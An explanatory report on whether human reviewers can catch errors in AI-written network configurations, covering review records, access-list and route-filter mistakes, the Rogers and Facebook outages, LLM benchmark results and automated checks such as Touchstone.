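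*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would make it less risky for doctors to use AI, but a broad shield could also give them less reason to check its output. A shield that covered only doctors who followed the AI's advice would encourage deference even more. A narrower rule could protect doctors who reviewed a case carefully, whether or not they agreed with the AI, but it would require evidence of what they did.

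### What a record of review should contain

Evidence of careful work seems to influence jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The error and the harm were the same whether the radiologist had read the scan once or twice. When the radiologist had read it only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

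Reading twice may protect the radiologist more than the patient, since deciding first did not make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound trial. A record should therefore show whether review works, as well as whether the reviewer followed a respectable procedure. It would need to include:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's training and her power to reject the output | She could have changed the result |
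| The AI's version, its output and the evidence on her screen | The error was visible to her |
| Her own view before she saw the AI's answer, if she gave one | Her judgement was independent |
| Her decision and a specific reason, for approvals as well as rejections | She considered this case |
| Her workload that day and the time she spent | She had time to check |
| How often she and her colleagues catch planted errors | Their checking finds errors |

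The AI Act will require much less. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must identify the people who verified a match, but their names can't show whether they looked at the picture.

Recording reasons for approvals matters because many systems require a reason only when a reviewer rejects something. This makes disagreeing more work than approving, and the records end up containing evidence against reviewers who disagreed but nothing about those who approved without reading. However, written reasons are easy to fake, as are reviewing times.

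Results from planted errors are the hardest entry to fake, but an organisation may prefer to avoid the test. If its reviewers catch 14% of planted errors, a patient's lawyer could use that figure in court. An organisation that never ran the test can still say that a qualified person approved every output. Regulators could remove this incentive by making the test compulsory for high-risk systems and treating a missing result as a failed one.

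## What must a reviewer see in a network configuration?

A network configuration is the set of commands that tells a router, switch or firewall how to handle traffic. Some mistakes in it are visible to anyone who reads the commands in order. Others depend on how one device affects the rest of the network, and a reviewer who sees only that device's commands can't find them. A record of what was on the reviewer's screen therefore helps to establish whether she had a fair chance of finding an error.

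### Addresses, routes and filters

Data crosses a network in small pieces called packets, each labelled with the address of its destination. Devices called routers read this address and forward the packet towards it. An address such as 10.0.5.7 consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, each stored in 8 bits.

Engineers describe a block of addresses by its prefix, the part that all the addresses share. The prefix 10.0.0.0/8 fixes the first 8 bits, so it covers every address that starts with 10, about 16.8 million. The prefix 10.0.5.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits, so it covers only the 256 addresses that start with 10.0.5, all of which are also in the larger block.

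An access list is a set of rules that permit or deny packets according to their source, destination and type. A company might use one to let staff open a web page on a server but not log in to the server itself.

A router also needs routes, each of which gives the next step towards a particular prefix. Routers share routes through routing protocols. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) mainly carries routes between separate networks, such as those of two phone companies, and Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) carries them between the routers of a single network. A route filter controls which routes a router accepts or passes on. A mistake in an access list usually affects only the packets that reach one router, but a mistake in a route filter can change the routes that many other routers use.

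### How engineers review a change

A change starts with an intent, which is what the operator wants the network to do, stated separately from the commands that achieve it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, divides the work into five stages. Engineers establish the intent, write the change, check it against the organisation's rules and deploy it in phases. They then monitor the network so they can restore the old configuration if something goes wrong.

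The reviewer often sees the change as a diff, a display of the lines it adds and removes. She compares these lines with what the change is meant to do, looks at any test results, and approves the change or sends it back. The team then schedules an approved change for a time when few people are using the network.

A reviewer may learn little about the change's effects from the test results. According to *Aether* (2026), a paper on testing network changes, common automation tools check that a configuration is well formed and consistent, but not whether it will break something elsewhere. Engineers who have no spare devices to test on may check a design on paper, using their own expertise. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes this as impractical for large, complex networks.

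### A mistake that the text shows

Suppose a company's access list permits all traffic to 10.0.0.0/8. The company wants to stop people from using Telnet, an old method of remote login, on a group of servers at 10.0.5.0/24, so an engineer adds a line. On a router made by Cisco, the list might now read:

```
access-list 101 permit ip any 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255
access-list 101 deny tcp any 10.0.5.0 0.0.0.255 eq telnet
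```

Here "any" means any source. In the numbers after each address, 0 means the corresponding part of the address must match and 255 means it can be anything, so "10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255" is another way to write 10.0.0.0/8.

As Cisco explains in its guide to access lists, a router compares each packet with the lines from top to bottom and stops at the first match. If no line matches, it denies the packet. A packet from a Telnet login to 10.0.5.7 matches the first line because the address starts with 10, so the router lets it through. Every packet that could match the deny line also matches the line above it, so the deny line never takes effect.

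Swapping the two lines fixes the problem. The router then stops Telnet logins to the 256 addresses and still permits all other traffic to addresses that start with 10. Network Computing's general rule is to put the most specific entries near the top.

The mistake is easy to make because Cisco routers add new lines to the end of a list unless the engineer specifies a position. The denial is a valid command, so the router accepts it. A test that checks only whether ordinary traffic still gets through would also pass. To expose the mistake, someone would have to try the remote login that the company wanted to block.

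A reviewer can find this mistake without knowing anything about other routers, but she needs to see the whole list. If the diff shows only the added line, she sees a sensible rule that denies remote login to the right addresses. In a list of 300 lines, the earlier line that overrides it by permitting those logins may be several screens further up. She also needs to see where the router uses the list, because an access list has no effect until another command applies it to one of the router's connections.

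She also needs to know what the configuration is meant to do. The text shows that the denial does nothing, but not whether the engineer should move it or delete it. If administrators now log in to those servers by Telnet, moving the line to the top would lock them out.

### A mistake that the text does not show

A route filter can be valid on its own router and still bring down other routers. Suppose router D connects a company to the internet and holds a million routes. The company's core routers, which carry traffic between its regions, can each hold 200,000 routes and need only 2,000 of D's. A filter on D therefore passes on only the routes in a list called COMPANY-SITES.

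An engineer replaces that list during an upgrade and tidies up by deleting the line that refers to it. The diff shows one deleted line. But that line was the filter's only condition, so D now passes on every route it has. D keeps working because it already held a million routes. The core routers receive five times as many routes as they can hold and crash, cutting off even customers whose traffic never goes through D.

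When a filter requires a route to meet several conditions, deleting the line for one of them can let more routes through. This is easy to get wrong, because removing the name of a list looks like removing permission for the routes on it.

To predict the crash, the reviewer would need answers to several questions:

| Question | Where she could find the answer |
|---|---|
| What conditions remain in the filter? | D's full configuration |
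| What does D do with routes that no filter stops? | D's standard settings and the manufacturer's manual |
| How many routes does D hold? | The running router |
| How many routes can the core routers hold? | Their specifications and tests |
| Do the core routers reject routes above a safe limit? | The core routers' configurations |

Only the first answer is certain to be in D's configuration file. The number of routes can also grow without anyone editing a configuration, so a deletion that was harmless last year could cause a crash today. An AI system that receives only D's configuration would lack the same facts as the reviewer, and so would a second AI system checking the same text.

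A real change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows how harmless such a deletion can look. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that the company wanted its Miami router to stop announcing routes to a data centre in Bogotá. Its automation software deleted one line from each of nine routing policies. Each line had limited part of a policy to the Bogotá addresses. Without it, the policy accepted every route of type "internal", and the Miami router announced all of these to neighbouring networks.

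Those networks began sending the Miami router traffic that was meant for other companies. The leak lasted 25 minutes, congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta and caused the router to discard up to about 12 gigabits of traffic per second. Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance".

A reviewer who saw the full policies could have noticed that "internal" was the only condition left. To recognize this as a mistake, she would also have needed to know that, on this make of router, "internal" covers routes that Cloudflare had learned from other companies and shared among its own routers.

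### Looking at effects instead of commands

Engineers can get around some of these limits by comparing the network's behaviour before and after a change. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers do this on the main international network of a large cloud provider. A simulator works out the paths that the last hour's traffic would take under the old and new configurations. It groups traffic that takes the same paths, and engineers read through the groups whose paths change.

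One change took the engineers four attempts over three weeks. They wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B. The first version did nothing because region B's routers gave their own path a higher priority, which the engineers for region A didn't know. The second moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted traffic that should have stayed where it was. The third fixed the typo, but some of the traffic still went through region B because of an old mistake in another setting. The second version had the same problem, but the engineers had missed it among all the unwanted changes.

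This is good evidence for review, since the engineers seem to have caught three faulty versions before putting any into use. If they had only read the commands, they might have caught nothing except perhaps the typing error. But Xu and colleagues report that other errors reach the network and have widespread effects.

A change can alter the paths of anywhere from tens of groups to more than 10,000, but an experienced engineer can check only tens of groups a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 groups would take 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check a sample. If ten of the 10,000 are wrong and an engineer checks 100 at random, she has about a 90% chance of missing all ten.

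Reading the differences also reveals unwanted changes better than missing ones. A path that should have moved but didn't won't appear in the list. The list also omits any problem with traffic that didn't flow during the last hour, such as a monthly transfer of payroll data.

Some of this work could be done by a network verifier, a program that uses configurations to compute how a network will behave and checks that behavior against stated rules. The cloud provider already had one, but used it to check broad rules, not the details of each change.

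### Rogers, July 2022

Two large outages give a baseline for review without AI, because people planned the changes and their employers had processes for checking them. The outages show what experienced organisations can miss, but not how often such review fails, since changes that reviewers stopped or that worked properly don't make the news.

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost mobile, internet or landline service, and many couldn't reach emergency services. Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned the main public investigation, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m., its staff deleted a filter from a distribution router, which connects the core to the parts of the network nearer to customers.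 Core routers began to fail within two minutes.

The cause was much like the invented example. Rogers's distribution routers had a standard configuration that passed internet routes from BGP into OSPF unless a filter stopped them. Without the filter, the routes flooded the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept. Rogers used equipment from two manufacturers. According to a company letter attached to the *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (2022), Rogers's technology chief, one manufacturer guarded against such floods by limiting the routes that distribution routers sent, while the other relied on controls at the core.

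Rogers first rated the upgrade as high-risk, then rated later phases as medium and then low because its risk formula lowered the rating after earlier successes. But those successes involved different changes, so they gave little evidence about whether deleting this filter was safe. Even five successes with identical changes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 45%.

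The investigators, Xona Partners, found that the low rating freed staff from extra scrutiny, higher-level approval and laboratory testing, but Rogers (2022) told the regulator that testing and review had "remained at the highest level". Rogers said that it had tested the network design, that other engineers had reviewed the step-by-step procedure, and that the change had passed a full technical and business review. It also confirmed that deleting the filter was part of the approved procedure.

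Both accounts could be true if Rogers did more than its rules required. But testing a network's design is not the same as testing the deletion of a particular filter, and Xona Partners lists limited laboratory testing of configuration changes among Rogers's weaknesses. Rogers also had a reason to tell its regulator it had been careful. If its account is right, the case is stronger evidence against human review, because several groups examined the plan and approved it. Under either account, the staff who made the change were following the procedure, so the mistake was in the plan.

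A reviewer could have seen the deletion beforehand and recognised the danger without calculating anything, since the industry normally treats changes to such filters as high-risk and tests them in a laboratory first. The stated reason may have made the deletion look safer. Xona Partners describes it as an attempt to clean up the configuration, and cleanup was the kind of change that programmers in Rahman and colleagues' survey were most willing to accept without further explanation. Rogers said instead that it wanted to prevent service from degrading, but withheld the details from the public version of its reply.

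A reviewer couldn't have predicted the crash from the deleted line alone. In the CRTC's *Commission Letter addressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2022), the regulator asked Rogers which lines it had removed, why, what it had expected to happen, and what the routers did by default. A reviewer could have asked the engineers the same questions before the change. The question about the default matters most, because it would have led her to ask where the routes would go once the filter was gone.

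The missing limit on the core routers was harder to notice. It had never been there, so no diff would have shown its absence. A reviewer would have had to open the configurations of routers that weren't part of this step and notice that the limit was missing. A laboratory test might have revealed the problem, but only if the test routers received about as many routes as the real ones.

Xona Partners concludes that such a limit could have prevented the failure. It would have protected the network even if every reviewer had missed the mistake, so it is a more dependable safeguard than another round of approval. Deploying the change in phases gave little protection, because the fault spread beyond the routers where Rogers introduced it.

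The outage also shows how expensive a missed error can be. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because its engineers reached their equipment through the same network that had failed. It had also made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Rogers credited customers about C$150 million. If an extra laboratory test costs C$100,000 and would reliably prevent such an outage, it is worth running if the chance of one is above 1 in 1,500, even without counting the harm to people who couldn't call for help.

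### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres (Facebook, 2021). A command meant to assess how much capacity was available disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug prevented the tool from stopping this one.

A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into addresses. If one of these servers lost contact with the data centres, it stopped announcing its own address through BGP. The rule is sensible when one site has a fault, because users can go to another. But every site lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their addresses, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers.

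It is unclear whether a reviewer could have spotted the danger in the command. Facebook has not published the command or explained the bug, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its blog post. If the command contained an instruction to shut down links, a careful reviewer might have caught it. But if it looked like a simple measurement and other software turned it into a shutdown, reading it would not have revealed the danger.

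In the second case, the reviewer would have needed a preview of the connections the command could alter. Because the command was meant only to measure capacity, that list should have been empty, and even one connection on it would have been a reason to stop. Facebook could also have run measurements from an account without permission to change anything, so that no reviewer would have had to notice the problem.

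The audit tool also needed review. People who trust an automatic check have less reason to examine each command, so a fault in the check can go unnoticed until someone issues a dangerous command. Facebook could have looked for such faults by giving the tool harmful commands in a simulated network and counting how many it stopped, much as an organisation can test human reviewers with planted errors. The company doesn't say whether it did this.

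Facebook held drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credits them with helping it restore service safely. But it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone. Such a drill might have exposed the problem with the DNS rule. A reviewer reading one server's configuration would probably have approved the rule. To find the problem, she would have had to ask what would happen if every server followed the rule at the same time.

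## How often are AI-written network configurations wrong?

The error rate depends mostly on the task. By 2026, a good language model could translate a simple request into a formal rule with almost no errors. But in the largest test of repairing faulty networks, the best model fully fixed only about a quarter of the networks. Error rates for writing a configuration from scratch and for working as an agent on a running network fall somewhere in between, though the tests differ too much to rank the tasks exactly.

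### Translating a request into a formal rule

An operator might write that Barcelona must be able to reach 100.0.9.0/24. An AI model turns this sentence into a record with fixed fields, which another program can check or convert into commands. NetConfEval, a set of test tasks from 2024, was an early attempt to measure how well models do this. Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that NetConfEval's developers tested models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and CodeLlama, and that accuracy depended on how many requirements a model translated at once. KTH, the Swedish university where some of the developers worked, said in its announcement *NetConfEval accepted at CoNEXT 2024* that small models could translate requests, but only larger ones such as GPT-4 could write code that controls a network.

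Newer models have almost solved the translation part. In *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026), GPT-5.5 translated 99.2% of 500 NetConfEval requests correctly. At that accuracy, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors makes the output worse overall if she introduces errors into more than 0.4% of the correct translations.

NetConfEval's requests follow templates and involve only three kinds of rule, so they are easier than much real work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that covers more than networks, finds that models usually write formal rules in a valid form but get the meaning wrong more often than the form. It found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. A request to "keep guests away from the finance systems" is closer to an open-ended task, because someone has to decide which addresses belong to guests and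 which systems count as finance.

### Writing a configuration from scratch

In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) tested whether a chatbot's first answer produces a working network. He gave the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) and Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3) the same short prompt and a diagram of six Cisco routers. The routers formed two networks of three, with OSPF inside each network and BGP between them. He pasted each chatbot's commands into emulated routers without changing the approach or asking for corrections.

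Every router needed to learn routes to six prefixes that it wasn't directly connected to. The table shows how many it learned:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two border routers | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Each of the four inner routers | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini's configuration passed routes from OSPF to BGP but not from BGP back to OSPF, so each border router had routes to the other network but did not pass them to the inner routers. Le Chat's configuration passed routes in neither direction and ran OSPF on the link meant for BGP. It also identified the two networks by different numbers than the diagram did, and added commands to set addresses although the prompt said the addresses were already in place.

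ChatGPT's perfect score shows that it can do the task, but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Politis asked each chatbot once, and after a single success the true failure rate could still be as high as 95%. His score also counts missing routes but not unwanted ones. Passing every BGP route into OSPF was correct in this small network, but doing the same without a filter at Rogers crashed the core routers.

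### Repairing a faulty network

Cornetto, a test of 231 faulty networks, is much harder. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) generated working configurations for maps of real networks with 20 to 754 devices, then inserted between one and eight faults, such as a wrong address range or a missing filter. The configurations averaged about 16,000 lines, and the faults changed about 50 of them. In the worst case, the faults broke half of the rules the network was supposed to satisfy.

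Nine models each received the map, the configurations and a list of the broken rules. Each had to name the faulty routers, explain what was wrong and write replacement lines. A network verifier then computed how the repaired network would behave.

Suppose the faults break 100 rules, and a repair restores 70 of them but breaks 10 others. The fix score is 70 out of 110, or 64%, and the regression rate is 10 out of 110, or 9%. A repair counts as a full success only if it restores every broken rule and breaks no others. These are the results for the five models with the highest fix scores:

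| Model | Diagnosis score | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.8% | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.1% | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |

All nine models scored higher on diagnosis than on repair. The two scores measure different things, and the diagnoses were graded by three language models, two of which were also being tested. But the researchers could check the models' lists of faulty routers exactly, and those scores were also higher than the repair scores. In some cases a model correctly identified the problem but failed to fix it. A reviewer who finds the explanation convincing should therefore still check the commands.

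Models often found some of the faults and stopped. As the number of faults rose, they identified a smaller share, although those they reported were slightly more likely to be real. Repairs also got worse as configurations got longer. Even so, models nearly always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, which suggests that they need to see the whole network, as a human reviewer does.

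The models in this test had to give their repair in one go. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same 231 networks, let smaller models open files as needed and edit in steps. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% in the original test to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from 12.8% to 4.4%. When it could also run the verifier before submitting, its regression rate fell to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, to 40.8%. The researchers suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious. With the verifier and all the files supplied at the start, its fix score reached 49.1% without breaking more rules.

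### Working as an agent on a running network

An agent can send a command, see the result and try again. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small networks of emulated routers, with 480 tasks made up of five versions each of 96 types. An agent had 20 turns to read configurations, enter commands and run checks before submitting its work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

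The researchers tested two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek V4 models, each with and without extended reasoning before acting. The table shows results for each model's better setting. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and covers only runs in which the agent tried to configure something and then submitted its work.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks fully passed | Submitted work that was wrong |
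|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.1% | 85.2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.3% | 79.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 42.1% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 9.4% | 83% |

About one task in seven failed at least one test, even though the average was 96.1%. The last column may matter most to a reviewer, because she usually sees work that an agent has declared finished. About one in 23 submissions from DeepSeek V4 Pro would contain a mistake, as would most submissions from the smallest model.

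Some agents didn't know the right command. One that had to summarise routes in RIP, an older protocol, used a workaround from BGP and OSPF. Others kept checking the network without finishing the job. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with long reasoning, partly because in 7.9% of its runs it sent several actions at once, received an error message and submitted without having configured anything. Agents also changed details that the task specified. One replaced the given addresses with its own scheme, which made sense in itself but didn't fit the network.

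Liu and colleagues' tests mainly check whether the agent did what the operator asked, so an agent could pass them all and still leak routes or cut off a part of the network that the task didn't mention. The test networks are also small. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) estimates that production networks have 100 to 1,000 times as many configuration items as its own test network, which is already larger than the live test networks it surveyed.

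Other tests suggest that agents do worse as the work gets harder. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) found that four agents could complete basic configuration tasks but did badly on expert-level ones. In *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), larger models were better at detecting that a network had a problem, but still struggled to locate the fault and find its cause.

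### A chatbot on a large demonstration network

Engineers at work ask for help with much more than configurations. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) reports on ShowNet, a network of about 700 devices that engineers build each year for a trade show near Tokyo. For two weeks in 2025, 105 of them used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot could search design documents, read support tickets and run commands on devices, but the researchers had disabled its ability to change configurations.

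Engineers rated 389 of the chatbot's 4,007 answers, and 68.1% of the ratings were positive. The best-rated use was checking the state of the network, such as asking which of the core routers' BGP connections were down, with 77% positive ratings. For troubleshooting, 58.7% were positive. The experts who ran the network used the chatbot more for these two jobs, while junior engineers mostly asked it to explain technologies and configurations. In one case, an engineer asked why a switch used only one of several available routes, and the chatbot correctly named the two missing settings.

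It also gave an engineer commands for the wrong operating system, and it often made mistakes with devices whose manuals weren't public. Syntax errors caused 14.9% of the 1,427 commands it ran to fail. When asked for links that used a certain protocol and had the wrong packet size, it combined both steps in one command, which failed. When someone asked about the tickets assigned to an organisation, none of the tickets it listed existed.

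The study doesn't record how engineers noticed each mistake. A failed command produces an error message, and anyone could have looked up the invented tickets and found they didn't exist. A wrong explanation is harder to catch, especially for an engineer who didn't know the answer. Junior engineers gave about 60% of the ratings, so some answers rated positively may have been plausible but wrong. Engineers also left 90% of answers unrated. The 68.1% therefore measures how helpful the rated answers seemed, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

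Specialists from equipment manufacturers rated only 44% of the chatbot's answers positively, although they rated just 32 answers. Nakamura and Eguchi think this was because the specialists had less guidance on what the chatbot could do, and so asked it for things it couldn't do. The specialists may also have been better at spotting mistakes about their own products.

### How far the age of the models limits the scores

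Most of these scores come from models that were no longer the best available in December 2026. GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Nakamura and Eguchi published, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models in Protogeros and colleagues' repair test. DeepSeek V4 is more recent, but it was never the strongest model on the market. Politis deliberately used free chatbots, which lack the features that paying customers get.

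Today's best models would probably repair more than a quarter of the networks in Cornetto, particularly if they could work in steps and run a verifier. The size of the improvement is harder to predict. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the fix score rose by 12 points, but the share of networks fully repaired rose by only 2.6 points, or about six networks. The regression rate also rose, from 5.3% to 8.6%, so a newer model may fix more faults without being less likely to break what already works.

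The tests are also easier than real work in some ways. Cornetto gives the model a complete list of broken rules, which an engineer facing an outage seldom has. The agent tests use small networks and clear instructions. A company would therefore be wrong to apply any of these percentages directly to its own network. It could instead have its chosen model attempt some of the company's past changes, run the results in a simulator and count the errors.

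### Four kinds of error a reviewer meets

The percentages also treat all errors alike, though some are far easier for a reviewer to catch than others:

| How the error shows itself | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The device rejects the command | A command for the wrong operating system | The device's replies |
| The text shows it | An address that differs from the one in the task | The request and the full configuration |
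| Only the network's behaviour shows it | A repair that breaks a route elsewhere | A simulation or test of the whole network |
| The output is faithful, but the request was mistaken | Access for a group that includes people a security rule excludes | The operator's real aim and the existing rules |

**Rejected commands** are the easiest errors to notice and are becoming rare in stronger models. The router or the agent's software rejected 45.5% of actions by Qwen3-8B when it ran without long reasoning, but only 2% of those by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Rejected commands can still do harm if nobody reads the replies, because a router may accept the other lines. In a run that Liu and colleagues print in full, a router accepted a new access list but rejected the next command, which was meant to use the list, so only half of the change was made.

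**Errors in the text** include the wrong identification numbers in Le Chat's configuration. A reviewer who has both the request and the output can find these by comparing them. Some can be found only by comparing two files, as when the routers at either end of a link have different address ranges, because each file looks reasonable by itself.

Errors in behaviour can appear on a device that has nothing wrong with it. Gemini left out one transfer of routes on the border routers, and the symptom appeared on the inner routers. An expert who read the border routers' files might have noticed the omission, but someone who reviewed only an inner router's file would have had little chance.

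In another example, from the run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent entered a command to steer traffic for one prefix, then a similar command for another prefix on the same link. Both commands were valid and the router accepted them without an error message, but the second replaced the first. The agent discovered the problem only when it looked at the routes and saw that traffic for the first prefix was still taking the old path.

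None of these studies counts how many errors fall into each group. But DeepSeek V4 Pro failed about 15% of tasks in its better setting even though the routers accepted nearly all its commands. As models improve, reviewers will probably see fewer obvious errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the network's behaviour or the request.

**Mistaken requests** can produce a wrong result even if the model does exactly what the operator asked. Rules in an access list often overlap, so a correct new rule can have different effects depending on where it goes. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,088 access lists on a university network and found that 37.7% contained overlapping rules that conflicted. Excluding the simplest cases, in which one rule covers everything another does, the figure was about 18.6%. In a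 small trial, GPT-4 wrote every new rule correctly, but the operator still had to say which existing rules each new one should override.

An operator can also ask clearly for something that the organisation forbids. For example, an operator might ask to give all engineers access to a server when a standing rule bars contractors, some of whom are in the engineering group. A model can translate this request perfectly, and only someone who knows who is in the group would notice the error. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) found that fine-tuned models translated requests well but missed 35% to 48% of those that violated an existing security policy. The models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7), and they missed fewer violations when they had to look up facts such as group membership first.

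Operators may get better questions from a stronger model, but it can't account for an aim they never stated or a fact nobody gave it. The tests provide little evidence of how well models cope with this. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) observes that developers have built and tested troubleshooting agents on incidents where the fault was real and the report was accurate. In practice, a user may report a broken network when the problem is her own laptop, and an agent that relies on her report could change a configuration that was correct.

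## Which checks on a network configuration can be automated, and what is left to the reviewer?

Programs can test a configuration before anyone reviews it, and can keep testing while engineers deploy it. Each kind of check needs different information and misses different errors:

| Check | What it takes in | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax parser | The commands | The device should accept them | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
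| Intrinsic check | The request and the AI's output | The output avoids certain definite mistakes | Every other mistake |
| Network verifier | The configurations, a map of the links and a list of rules | The computed behaviour satisfies the rules | Features the program models wrongly, and rules nobody wrote |
| Emulation | The configurations and the manufacturers' router software | The network behaves as expected in the situations tested | Other situations, and limits of the real hardware |
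| Gradual rollout | A few real routers and measurements of their traffic | Nothing measurable has gone wrong so far | Slow or unmeasured harm, and faults that spread at once |

### Syntax parsing

A parser checks each command against the grammar of the device's configuration language. It runs in almost no time and catches misspelt keywords and commands meant for another make of router.

A parser can't detect a valid command that has the wrong effect. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives two commands for the same port on a Juniper switch that differ by one character. One ends in "mac-limit 10" and admits up to ten device addresses, while the other ends in "mac-limit 1" and admits only one. A parser accepts both because both are valid, but the right number depends on what the company wants.

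Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* when they asked GPT-4 to add a label to certain routes. The model tended to leave out the word "additive", without which the command deletes every label the route already has.

### Intrinsic checks

An intrinsic check is a cheap deterministic test that every correct output must pass, though some wrong outputs pass it too. Masood and Nofal write this as:

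P(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y, s)

Here P means that output y is correct for request x, and Q means that y passes the check, which may also use s, the known facts about the network. Since P implies Q but Q does not imply P, an output that fails the check must be wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

For example, the request to let Barcelona reach 100.0.9.0/24 should become:

```
{"reachability": {"barcelona": ["100.0.9.0/24"]},
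 "waypoint": {}, "loadbalancing": {}}
```

One check requires every place and prefix in the output to appear in the request, so it would reject a translation that contained 100.0.8.0/24. The other requires the number of rules to roughly match the number of requirements, so it would reject a translation that left out most of a long request.

Suppose the request also lets Geneva reach 100.0.4.0/24, and the model swaps the two prefixes. Both rules are now wrong, but the output passes both checks because every place and prefix comes from the request and there are still two rules.

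### How well Touchstone's checks worked

Masood and Nofal built such checks into Touchstone, a system they described in September 2026. It is for operators who don't want to send their configurations to an outside AI company. Seven language models, small enough for an operator to run on its own computers, each answer the request. Touchstone then combines their answers by a vote, giving more weight to models that did well on practice examples. For translated requests, it votes on each rule separately, so it can assemble a correct answer from several partly correct ones.

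Touchstone then gives the result a confidence score based on how much the models agree and what the checks found. If the score is below 0.6, it sends the request to GPT-5.5, along with any errors the checks found. The false-accept rate is the share of outputs a check accepts that are wrong.

| Task | Best small model | Touchstone | GPT-5.5 alone | Sent to GPT-5.5 | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
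| Finding contradictions | 84.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Translating requests | 74.0% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 17% | 5.6% |
| Log templates: OpenSSH | 74.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 37% | 27.7% |
| Log templates: HDFS | 86.3% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7% | 14.4% |
| Log templates: Proxifier | 65.0% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 42% | 30.0% |
| Writing routing code | 12.5% | 50% | 50% | 75% | not given |
| Telecoms knowledge | 78.0% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 16% | no check |

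The check for contradictions lists each place and prefix in the requirements and looks for a pair that one sentence allows and another forbids. Masood and Nofal observed no false accepts with it, but they ran only 500 test cases, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Touchstone got 1.4% of these cases wrong, probably through false alarms, because the check can prove that two requirements conflict but can't prove that none do.

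The check for log templates is much weaker. A log is a device's record of events, and a template replaces the varying details with wildcards, so that "Failed password for invalid user admin" becomes "Failed password for invalid user \*". The check tests whether the template can reproduce the original line. A template consisting of a single wildcard can reproduce any line, so it passes but is useless. On the OpenSSH logs, more than a quarter of the templates that passed were wrong. Touchstone still reached 99.7% there because it sent over a third of the lines to GPT-5.5, so the high score is weak evidence that the check works.

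Even the strongest check is no help if the models don't produce a good answer. For routing code, the check runs each program against test cases. The small models together solved only two of the eight problems, so Touchstone sent the other six to GPT-5.5.

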